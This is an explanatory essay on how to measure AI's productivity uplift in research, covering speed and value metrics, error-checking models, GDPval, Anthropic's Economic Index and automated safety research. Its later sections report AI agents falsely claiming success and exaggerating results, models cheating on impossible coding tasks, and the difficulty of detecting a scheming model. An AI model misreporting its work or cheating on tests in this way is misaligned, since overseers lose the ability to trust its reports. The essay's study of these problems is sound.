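The ordering also assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and spend their time where it creates the most value. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was speeding them up, but it slowed them down. Suppose the engineer makes the same mistake. A pull request takes 1.25 hours with AI instead of one, but the engineer believes AI is a great help and spends six hours a day on pull requests instead of four. The engineer now produces two documents and 4.8 pull requests a day.

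Uplift on old tasks is 8/9, or 0.89. Uplift on new tasks is 6.8/8, or 0.85, so their order has reversed. Value has fallen to 0.77 of its old level, which is below both supposed limits, even though the engineer's pull requests have increased.

People also choose tasks for reasons that have little to do with the tasks' current value. They may practise with a tool that is slow now because they expect to benefit from it later, or because they enjoy using it. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, they said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. People may also not spend the time they save on more work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of generative AI users, found a correlation of just 0.008 between the time they reported saving and the change in their output.

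### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks is most misleading for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. METR calls these tasks *Cadillac tasks*. The name comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which compares AI to a sale that offers a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota, rather than one that makes every car cheaper. A buyer who would otherwise have bought the Toyota gains less than the full difference between the two prices.

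Cunningham also imagines an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who never bought gold saves nothing on what they used to buy. But if they now spend 1% of their income on gold objects, those objects would once have cost their entire income, so judging by what they buy now, they seem twice as rich.

Cunningham gives the example of spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. An eight-hour day's work would then take nearly 16 hours without ChatGPT, so uplift on new tasks is about 2. If Cunningham did no literature reviews before, uplift on old tasks is 1. These two limits leave a wide range for the value of the day's work, from no increase to about double. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how well one kind of work can replace another. If literature reviews always took up five minutes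 of the day and AI only made those minutes more productive, Cunningham's formula multiplies value by β^s, where β is the speedup on the task and s is its share of the day. A speedup of 96 on a ninety-sixth of the day then raises value by only 5%.

Knowing that people declined to do a task when it took longer can help to put a value on it. One of the two writers of *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt, but hadn't built them with earlier tools, which also cut the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app took 100 hours by hand, five hours with the earlier tools and half an hour now. Choosing not to build it when it took five hours suggests that the app was worth less than five hours of that person's time. The gain is then under 4.5 hours, although the time saved appears to be 99.5 hours. Cunningham proposes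 an experiment on the same principle, in which people must do a few minutes of a tedious chore before each task, to see which tasks they drop.

Researchers commonly seem to use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude in 2025 would not have happened without it. In METR's study of Claude Code transcripts, one staff member judged that 3.5 of eight pull requests were work they wouldn't have done without AI. According to METR, these made up about 47% of the time the eight would have taken by hand. If they were worth nothing, the time saved on all eight would overstate the value by nearly a factor of two.

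Work that nobody did before can still be valuable. The engineer who oversaw the 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 told Anthropic that they would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on them, which suggests that it thought they were worth less than that much work. The fixes could still have been very valuable, and Anthropic may have underestimated how much harm the errors did. METR points out that speed measures can exaggerate value, but can also miss it when AI makes important work possible that people couldn't do at all.

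### The survey of technical workers

METR's early-2026 survey tried to get people to report value directly. The medians were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. The survey ran from February to April and covered 349 people, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though far more of its own staff and their contacts did. METR warns that respondents may have unusual views about AI.

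The survey asked about value in three ways. Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* prints the wording, which in paraphrase is:

- How many people with your skills, but without AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- What share of your current value could you still deliver if you lost your AI tools?

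An answer of 50% to the last question means an uplift of 2. METR intended the second and third questions to give about the same result and was surprised when they didn't. It also found no clear sign that the first question gave the highest answers, which it had expected because several people working side by side have to coordinate.

METR was also surprised that the speed answers weren't further above the value answers. It had expected many cases like that of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Those four hours count as 120 hours of work, so the speedup for the week is 3.9x, even if the website hardly matters.

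The survey used the same wording for all three dates. The median respondent put the value uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The 1.3x figure is a reason for caution about the other two, because March 2025 fell within METR's first trial, when developers were also convinced that AI helped them. However, the survey covered different people doing different work.

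METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR leans toward the explanation that its staff know about the trial and have corrected their answers in the right direction. Alternatively, they might have corrected too far, or AI might help less with their work.

METR also examined the seven respondents who gave at least two value answers of 10x or more, and couldn't confirm any of their claims. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described AI doing work that seemed too good for the agents of the time. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

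### Doubts about the answers

METR concedes that value is "more opaque" than speed and harder for people to think about. One of the *Financial Times* journalists answered the months question by guessing that a month's work would have taken an extra week without AI, an uplift of 1.25. The journalist then added that two of those five days went on extras that readers might not have missed. The question asks only about equally valuable work, so if the extras added nothing, the answer should have been three extra days, or about 1.15. The journalist had just explained the difference between time and value, but still partly answered the question about time.

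METR argues that a question about speed is easier to answer than one about value, but measures the wrong thing and usually inflates the result. It finds the average answers about value plausible, but suspects that people would give lower ones if they thought for longer. It recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge other people's gains more soberly than workers judge their own.

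The survey also asked how much of a month's salary people would give up to keep AI tools for that month, and the median answer was 29%. METR considers this weak evidence, because most of the benefit goes to the employer and because a language model had to estimate the salaries. A better test would also ask employers, and would actually take AI away from some workers for a month.

Managers might also see a problem that no individual employee can. The other *Financial Times* journalist argues that one person's productivity means little inside an organisation, because the value of their work also depends on their colleagues. Anthropic reports that its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Each employee could honestly call a new tool valuable even if most of the tools went unused. METR accepts that individual value is only a stand-in for the whole organisation's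 progress.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* avoids part of this problem by asking about the company as a whole. It asks how many times as fast Anthropic's staff would have to do everything, including thinking and meetings, for the company to be indifferent to giving up AI. Redwood Research's rough guess in April 2026 was 1.55, far below the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff had reported in March on projects they would have done anyway. The survey's wording refers to the old tasks, so if the staff had answered about those and judged accurately, their value uplift would be at least 4. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of their new tasks instead.

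Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer value from what Anthropic's staff do. Kwa models the value of research as the square root of the product of two quantities, the amount of code and the amount of all other work, which fits researchers who spent half their time coding before AI. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, value rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The estimate hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up less important code, and to about 2 if AI's code is also nearly twice as wordy. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

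The method works only if researchers stop producing code that isn't worth their time. Kwa doubts that they always do, since coding with AI can be fun. He lists some barely useful projects at METR, including a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other.

### Pricing a result in advance

Another objection is that nobody can say what a research result is worth when it is new. Cunningham and Whitfill's definition in hours partly avoids this problem, because it requires researchers only to rank pieces of work, not to put a value on each one. For example, a researcher who finished a study and a replication last month with AI could answer METR's months question by deciding how many weeks of work without AI would have been equally good, perhaps six.

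A ranking is still a judgement about importance, and researchers can get it wrong. The replication may look like a minor extra now but prove the more useful of the two in five years. Averaging over many researchers would even out these mistakes, as long as some overrate their extra work and others underrate it. It wouldn't help if a whole field were wrong about which questions matter, because everyone's ranking would be wrong in the same direction.

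## How errors and checking change each figure

All five definitions of speedup depend on how often the AI's work is wrong and how long people take to find out. To see by how much, suppose a researcher needs *h* hours to get a result without AI. With AI, an attempt takes *a* hours and checking it takes *c* hours, and the attempt is correct and good enough with probability *q*, the success rate. Assume for now that checking is always accurate and that the researcher always succeeds without AI.

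The hours can be human hours or clock time, as long as all three are the same kind.

### Redoing and retrying

When an attempt fails, the researcher can do the work by hand. The attempt and the check always cost a + c hours, and a share 1 − q of attempts lead to another h hours of work. The average cost of a result is therefore

a + c + (1 − q)h

Alternatively, the AI can try again until an attempt passes. If every attempt has the same chance q, whatever happened before, this takes 1/q attempts on average, and the cost is

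(a + c)/q

The speedup is h divided by the cost. In the table, h is 10 hours, and a and c are one hour each.

| Success rate | Hours if the researcher redoes failures | Speedup | Hours if the AI retries | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 5.0 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.5 |

Someone who timed only the AI's attempt would report a speedup of 10 in every row.

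Both methods break even at a success rate of 0.2. Setting either cost equal to h and solving for q gives the same answer:

q = (a + c)/h

Retrying is the better method above the break-even point and the worse one below it, because a failed attempt leaves the researcher with the same choice and the same odds. Another attempt is therefore worth making only if the first one was; otherwise, each retry adds to the loss.

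The speedup can never exceed h/(a + c), even if the AI is always right. In the example that limit is 5. An AI that worked instantly would raise it only to 10, because the hour of checking would remain. Checking is already a large burden at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the agents employees worked with interactively were doing six hours of work for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half their working week.

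A faster or cheaper model can also make the work slower. Suppose a new model halves the time per attempt to half an hour but succeeds 35% of the time instead of 50%. With retries, a result now takes 1.5/0.35 = 4.3 hours instead of 4. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) similarly warns finance chiefs that a model with cheaper tokens may need more attempts, more time or more human review.

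### When the AI keeps failing at the same task

The retry formula assumes failures are independent, but a model that fails once at a task often fails again for the same reason. GPT-5, for example, failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours.

Suppose the AI always succeeds at a third of research tasks, always fails at another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its average success rate is still 0.5, so the first attempt is as useful as before. But two thirds of the failures are on tasks the AI always fails, so a second attempt succeeds only one time in six, which is below the break-even rate of 0.2. The researcher should therefore do the work by hand after the first failure, and the speedup is 1.4 instead of the 2.5 given by the retry formula.

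### OpenAI's GDPval

OpenAI applied both formulas to its own models using *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of office tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. On the 220 tasks in the published subset, the professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, and grading took an average of 109 minutes. The analysis uses the grading time as c and the model's win rate against the professional as q.

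| Model | Win rate | Model time only | One attempt, then redo by hand | Retry until satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

Including the time people spend checking and redoing their work reverses the order of the models. GPT-4o is the fastest by model time alone but becomes the slowest. Its win rate is far below the break-even rate of about 27%, so using it wastes time, and retrying wastes more. o4-mini's win rate is just above break-even.

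OpenAI announced the unadjusted result, that the model was roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) repeated the figure but noted that it includes only the model's running time and the price of using the model.

The adjusted figures rest on some harsh assumptions, such as counting a draft as a failure whenever the professional's version was better, even if the draft was usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, they judged only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If only those needed redoing, q would be about 82%, and the speedup from one attempt would be about 2.2. Lijo gives a range instead of a single figure, from 1.12 if every failed draft must be completely redone to 3.56 if repairs take no time. Even a perfect model with GPT-5's speed could not exceed 3.56, because review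 would still take 109 minutes.

The formulas also include time for reviewing the model's work but not the professional's. If every piece of human work needed the same 109-minute review, including work redone after a failed draft, GPT-5's speedup from one attempt would be 1.20 instead of 1.12. Patwardhan and colleagues think the retry figures are too low, because people improve their instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing.

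Other simplifications overstate the speedup. GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions, and the formula's *a* excludes the time needed to write them. An extra half hour of writing would reduce GPT-5's speedup from 1.12 to 1.04. The formula also multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, but models failed more often on longer tasks. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 12-hour tasks, and there are equally many of each. Multiplying the average failure rate of 60% by the average length of seven hours gives 4.2 hours of redoing per task, but the true figure is 5.2 because the longer tasks fail more often. With GDPval's review time and instant drafts, this correction lowers the speedup in the example from 1.16 to 1.0.

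Success rates have since risen. The website Aigazine reports that GPT-5.2 beat or tied with professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. If drafting and review took as long as they did with GPT-5, the speedup would be 1.7 with one attempt and 2.5 with retries. The limit would still be 3.56, so review time matters more than it did for the older models.

### Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic adjusted an estimate for the whole economy. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude read transcripts of its own use from November 2025 and estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. In conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, the average speedup was 9 times for tasks that required a high-school education and 12 times for those that required a college degree. The success rate fell slightly as tasks got harder, from 70% on those that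 required less than a high-school education to 66% on college-level ones.

They estimate from the unadjusted time savings that widespread use of these models would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade. Critics had objected that this ignores unreliable output and the time spent validating it. Multiplying each task's savings by its success rate lowers the estimate to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. If the tasks that AI speeds up least also hold back the rest of a job, the adjusted figures could be 0.8 and 0.6.

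This adjustment reduces the speedup less than GDPval's does. Appel and colleagues measure savings as the logarithm of the speedup, so a speedup of 12 with a success rate of 0.66 becomes 12 to the power 0.66, or 5.2. Under the redo formula, a 12-hour task that takes one hour with AI takes 1 + 0.34 × 12 = 5.1 hours on average once failures are included, a speedup of only 2.4. The logarithm accounts for most of the gap. The Index also leaves out the time spent on failed attempts. That makes sense if people use AI only for the parts of a task it does well, a possibility the report raises, but not if they discover the failure after trying. The estimated time with AI may already include some checking, so adding a separate c could count that checking twice.

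The later editions of the Index mainly covered other questions. In March, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, or 3 points higher on the same kind of task. The success rate therefore depends on the user as well as the model. In June, Anthropic (2026) changed its methods to handle long agent sessions and studied when people use Claude, what they produce and how they expect AI to affect their jobs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), also published in June, examined success rates in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

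In the January and March editions, Claude itself judged whether a conversation had succeeded. If it sometimes mistakes failure for success, the reported rate is higher than the real success rate, q. For example, a reported rate of 66% could mean that 60% of conversations succeeded and Claude counted 15% of the other 40% as successes by mistake.

### Errors that pass the check

Let b be the false-pass rate, the probability that a wrong result survives the check. Out of 100 attempts with q = 0.5 and b = 0.1, 50 are correct and 50 are wrong. The check catches 45 of the wrong ones and passes the other five, so the researcher accepts 55 results, of which 9% are wrong. In general, the wrong share of accepted results is

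(1 − q)b / (q + (1 − q)b)

When the AI is worse, a larger share of the results that pass the same check are therefore wrong. With b still at 0.1, that share is 1% if the AI succeeds 90% of the time and 29% if it succeeds 20% of the time. This assumes that the check never rejects a correct result.

Missed errors make the work look faster because nobody spends time fixing them. The redo time becomes a + c + (1 − q)(1 − b)h, and the retry time becomes (a + c)/(q + (1 − q)b). At q = 0.5, if the check misses half the errors (b = 0.5), the redo speedup rises from 1.4 to 2.2 and the retry speedup from 2.5 to 3.8. If the researcher skips the check, c is 0 and b is 1, so both speedups rise to 10, although half the results are wrong.

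To count the damage, let L be the harm done by one accepted error, measured in correct findings. If L is 5, one accepted error cancels out the benefit of five correct findings. Each attempt takes a + c hours and produces q correct findings and (1 − q)b accepted errors on average, so the net rate of useful findings per hour is

(q − (1 − q)bL) / (a + c)

Without AI, the researcher produces one correct finding every ten hours, or 0.1 per hour. Dividing the net rate by 0.1 gives a net speedup. In the table, b is 0.1 and the hours are the same as before.

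| Success rate | Wrong share of accepted results | Net speedup, L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 10 | L at which AI stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 29% | 0.6 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

A negative figure means that the accepted errors do more harm than the correct findings do good, so producing results faster increases the net harm. With a success rate of 0.9, the AI remains useful even if errors are very harmful. At 0.5, its usefulness depends almost entirely on L, which nobody knows precisely. An error that the next experiment exposes might do less harm than one correct finding does good, while an error that a whole field builds on could outweigh the benefit of hundreds of correct findings.

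METR remarks that some hard-to-check tasks need a success rate of at least 98%, and the formula helps interpret that threshold. If nobody can tell good work from bad, b is 1, and the net rate is positive only if q is greater than (1 − q)L. When q is 98%, the net rate is positive as long as one error does less harm than 49 correct findings do good.

Because L is so hard to measure, Lijo suggests reporting the harm per error at which AI stops being worthwhile and letting readers judge whether real errors do more harm than that. Lijo measures this harm in minutes rather than findings. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worthwhile as long as an error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later.

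Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got 84.5% of answers right. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and got 60% right. Using AI saved 11.5 minutes but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

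The consultants without AI also made mistakes, and so do researchers, so a comparison that counts only the AI's errors makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose 5% of a researcher's unaided results are wrong and nobody notices. With L at 5, the researcher's net rate without AI is (0.95 − 0.05 × 5)/10 = 0.07 per hour instead of 0.1. The AI with a success rate of 0.5 then has a net speedup of 1.8 instead of 1.3.

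### How long to keep checking

Researchers can lower b, the chance of missing an error, by raising c, the time they spend checking. In Lijo's model, an existing error takes five minutes to find on average, and b falls exponentially with c, as b = exp(−c/5) with c in minutes. Repairing an error takes ten minutes, and missing one loses the researcher 600 minutes.

Checking is worthwhile as long as another minute of it saves more than a minute of later trouble, which is true until the chance of an undetected error falls to 5/590, or 0.85%. This threshold is the same however often the AI errs. If 30% of its drafts contain an error, 18 minutes of checking is best, and if 3% do, six minutes is best, but 0.85% of the final results are wrong in both cases. A more accurate AI therefore makes the work faster but no more reliable, until fewer than 0.85% of its drafts contain an error and checking them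 no longer saves time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

This result holds only if people know the AI's error rate. Someone who believes it is 3% when it is 30% checks for six minutes instead of 18 and lets ten times as many errors through. Timing the work shows a saving of about 12 minutes per task, but the total loss is 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are included.

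Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from company accounts. In 30% of the briefs, one figure was wrong. When told this rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up seven fewer figures per brief on average, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. Based on the times given in its instructions, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of later trouble.

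The reviewer didn't follow the model exactly, because it nearly always checked either everything or nothing. The constant 0.85% also depends on the assumed exponential curve. But the prediction that too much trust makes work faster and worse holds for any curve. That is a reason to distrust time savings reported in a study that doesn't look for missed errors.

### The effect on each definition

The next table applies the model to all five definitions, still with hours of 10, 1 and 1, and with L equal to 1. Quality in fixed time is the chance of having a correct result after ten hours, which is enough for five AI attempts. The researcher without AI always has a correct result by then, so every entry is a ratio to the unaided researcher.

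| Definition | AI is never wrong | AI is wrong half the time, and the check catches every error | AI is wrong half the time, and the check misses half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fixed quality, failures redone by hand | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Time to fixed quality, AI retries | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Quality in fixed time | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 according to the check, 0.67 in fact |
| Output volume, counting every attempt | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
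| Rate of validated findings | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Value uplift | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The speedup in *time to fixed quality* falls when people catch errors and fix them, and rises when they miss errors, because timing stops before the work reaches the required quality. METR's 2025 trial timed fixes that reviewers requested before the code was merged, but didn't count errors that surfaced afterward. Lijo calculates from its data that the pre-merge fixes took 14.9 minutes per task when developers could use AI and 9.7 when they couldn't, though the difference could be due to chance.

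*Quality in fixed time* also falls when the researcher catches errors, because repairs take some of the available time. Missed errors raise the score if the scorer relies on the same check as the researcher, and lower it if the scorer can detect them. A final test on data that the researcher hasn't seen, as in TasteVal, can reveal some of these errors.

*Output volume* doesn't depend on the success rate if it includes failed attempts. Skipping the check would double it to 10. Errors can also raise it, because a mistake in a program and its correction count as two code changes, and a flawed paper may lead to a second paper that refutes it.

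Errors that the check catches lower the *rate of validated findings*, while missed errors raise it, because a wrong result that passes counts as validated. In this model the rate equals the retry speedup, because accepted results per hour is the reciprocal of hours per accepted result. A stricter check may therefore lower a laboratory's speedup from 3.8 to 2.5 while making its research more reliable.

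*Value uplift* falls with both kinds of error, and it is the only definition that includes the harm from accepted errors. But an estimate of value reflects only the errors that the person making it knows about. The people in METR's survey who valued their previous month's work could hardly have known which of their results would later prove wrong, so undetected errors probably raised their estimates.

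### Reports that overstate their results

An AI agent's report on its own work is the easiest thing to check, but it is often inaccurate. In the four research projects that Trehan and Chopra ran with AI agents, the models consistently reported success despite clear failures. The agent that evaluated the experiments tended to rely on the coding agent's reports instead of the raw logs, so it accepted the favourable summary and missed the problems. In one case, the models tested a new idea even though the existing method it built on was performing 95% below its published level, which made any comparison meaningless. Even in the project that led to an accepted paper, some degenerate output went unnoticed until a person stepped in.

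The drafts also exaggerated. Claude Code described its work as "the first ever paper" in its area or claimed "seminal contributions" regardless of the results, and Trehan and Chopra spent a round of editing toning down the claims. They suspect this comes from training that rewards models for being agreeable. These models were from 2025, but the newer ones in InnovationEval exaggerated too. Zhang and colleagues inspected AI-written papers and found that misreporting varies widely between agents.

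Trehan and Chopra recommend judging experiments from raw data and logs. That lowers b but raises c, and the reader must know enough to recognise a bad experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader can check an honest report in an hour and miss 10% of errors. With q at 0.5 and L at 2, the net speedup is 2.0. If the agent exaggerates, a reader might miss half the errors after half an hour with the report alone, but only 10% after three hours with the logs. Reading the logs reduces the net speedup to 1.0, so the AI saves no time. Relying on the report alone reduces it to zero, but the laboratory would count five times as many validated findings as it had without AI.

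## Whether safety results can be judged as well as capabilities results

People reading an agent's logs can catch only the mistakes they recognise. Researchers disagree about whether people can recognise mistakes as reliably in safety research as in capabilities research. If they can't, the false-pass rate is higher for safety results, and speedup figures that ignore missed errors will overstate the speedup more for safety research than for capabilities research.

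Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, sort research tasks by how well people can judge the results. *Crisp tasks*, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. *Fuzzy tasks* don't, but some are still easy to judge. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even if they can't state the rule they are applying. *Hard-to-supervise tasks* are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model, deliberately trained to misbehave, reveals about a much larger one. Averaging the judgements of more reviewers would reduce random errors, but it doesn't correct a bias that the reviewers share.

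### Proxies for the property that matters

Capabilities researchers usually work in a short loop of training a model, testing it on a benchmark and adjusting the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will behave badly once people rely on it, but they can't find out by giving a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm. They study proxies instead, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network, and somebody then has to judge what the results imply.

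Bowkis and colleagues describe the end product of automated safety research as an estimate of the probability that the next model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim. Even if every experiment is sound, people can combine the results wrongly because the results share assumptions. Their example is ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

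Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer begins by thinking a model is as likely to be scheming as not. A model that isn't scheming passes every test, and a scheming one passes each test with probability one half. If the tests are independent, the probability that a model with ten passes is scheming is

0.5¹⁰ / (1 + 0.5¹⁰) = 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten tests is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every one. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten is then 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101, and the probability that the model is scheming after ten passes is 0.101/1.101, or 9.2%. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would increase output tenfold but lower this probability only to 9.1%.

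Experts already disagree about real assessments of this kind, on questions that no benchmark could have settled. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and thought it didn't adequately support the conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

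Capabilities researchers also misjudge evidence, as scientists in every field do. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing usually corrects such mistakes, quickly in physics and more slowly in psychology. They argue that safety researchers can't rely on repeated testing, because they may discover that an assessment was overconfident only after a misaligned model has been released.

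This argument applies mainly to future systems. Bowkis and colleagues concede that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models frequently state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. Safety researchers can therefore learn from many of their own mistakes today. The danger is that methods that work on current models may fail on more capable ones.

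### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

People make undetected errors too, so Bowkis and colleagues have to explain why using AI would make the problem worse. Part of their answer is that training a model on human approval rewards work that looks right to human judges. On tasks that are hard to supervise, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those the judges don't notice, and further training can make them even harder to notice.

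AI agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being evaluated that it is in a test. Reviewers could easily fix this error once they knew about it, but a model can also detect much subtler clues about who wrote a test.

AI agents share training data and often the same weights, so a hundred agents may all make the same mistake, where a hundred people would have made different ones. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, and more shared assumptions can go unnoticed in a larger body of evidence. A method for aligning a system far more capable than people might depend on arguments that no person can follow.

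The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Current models do misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But researchers caught the models in these cases, so the rates are poor evidence that AI's errors escape detection. The point about unreadable arguments is a prediction about systems that don't yet exist.

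AI's work is also easier to inspect in some ways. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave extensive logs and written reasoning, and that a company can monitor an agent continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with a human employee. A reviewer can use logs to discover that an agent never ran an experiment it reported. Logs are much less useful for deciding whether a properly run experiment supports a conclusion about a different model, which is the judgement Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

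### Ten failures that can be scored

Much safety research doesn't require that judgement at every step, because researchers have already built tests for many kinds of misbehaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that had such tests.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user |
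| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it was only meant to process |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | Asserts under pressure what it privately treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
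| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. They began with a literature survey that other agents had prepared. Each then proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the score where the other four could see it. They repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

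The agents worked to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

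A model can learn to pass particular tests without changing its behaviour elsewhere, so Chen and colleagues added tests that the agents never saw. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. If each comparison were a coin flip, that would happen about once in a thousand times. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the target behaviour in almost every case in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

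The improvements were real but often partial. In comparisons that tested which parts of the system mattered, the full system closed 23% of the sycophancy gap in one case and 29% in another. Variety in the benchmarks also mattered, because agents that worked on only one benchmark didn't find methods that carried over to others.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

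The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of those failures, no human idea improved the safety score without damaging the model's other abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

Those hours can't be used to calculate a speedup in time to fixed quality. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and couldn't revise them, while the agents learned from every attempt. Nobody measured how long people would have needed to match the agents if they could also have run experiments. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at leading companies might have produced stronger ideas.

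The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods, whereas humans had about four ideas per failure, so luck probably inflates the agents' figure more. The held-out tests and audits make it unlikely that luck explains the whole gain, but the margin over the human ideas is less certain than the gain over the untrained model.

Each agent used about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting chips or the literature survey. An idea that took a researcher eight hours, at $150 an hour, cost $1,200. Thirty runs that started from a human idea scored about the same as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

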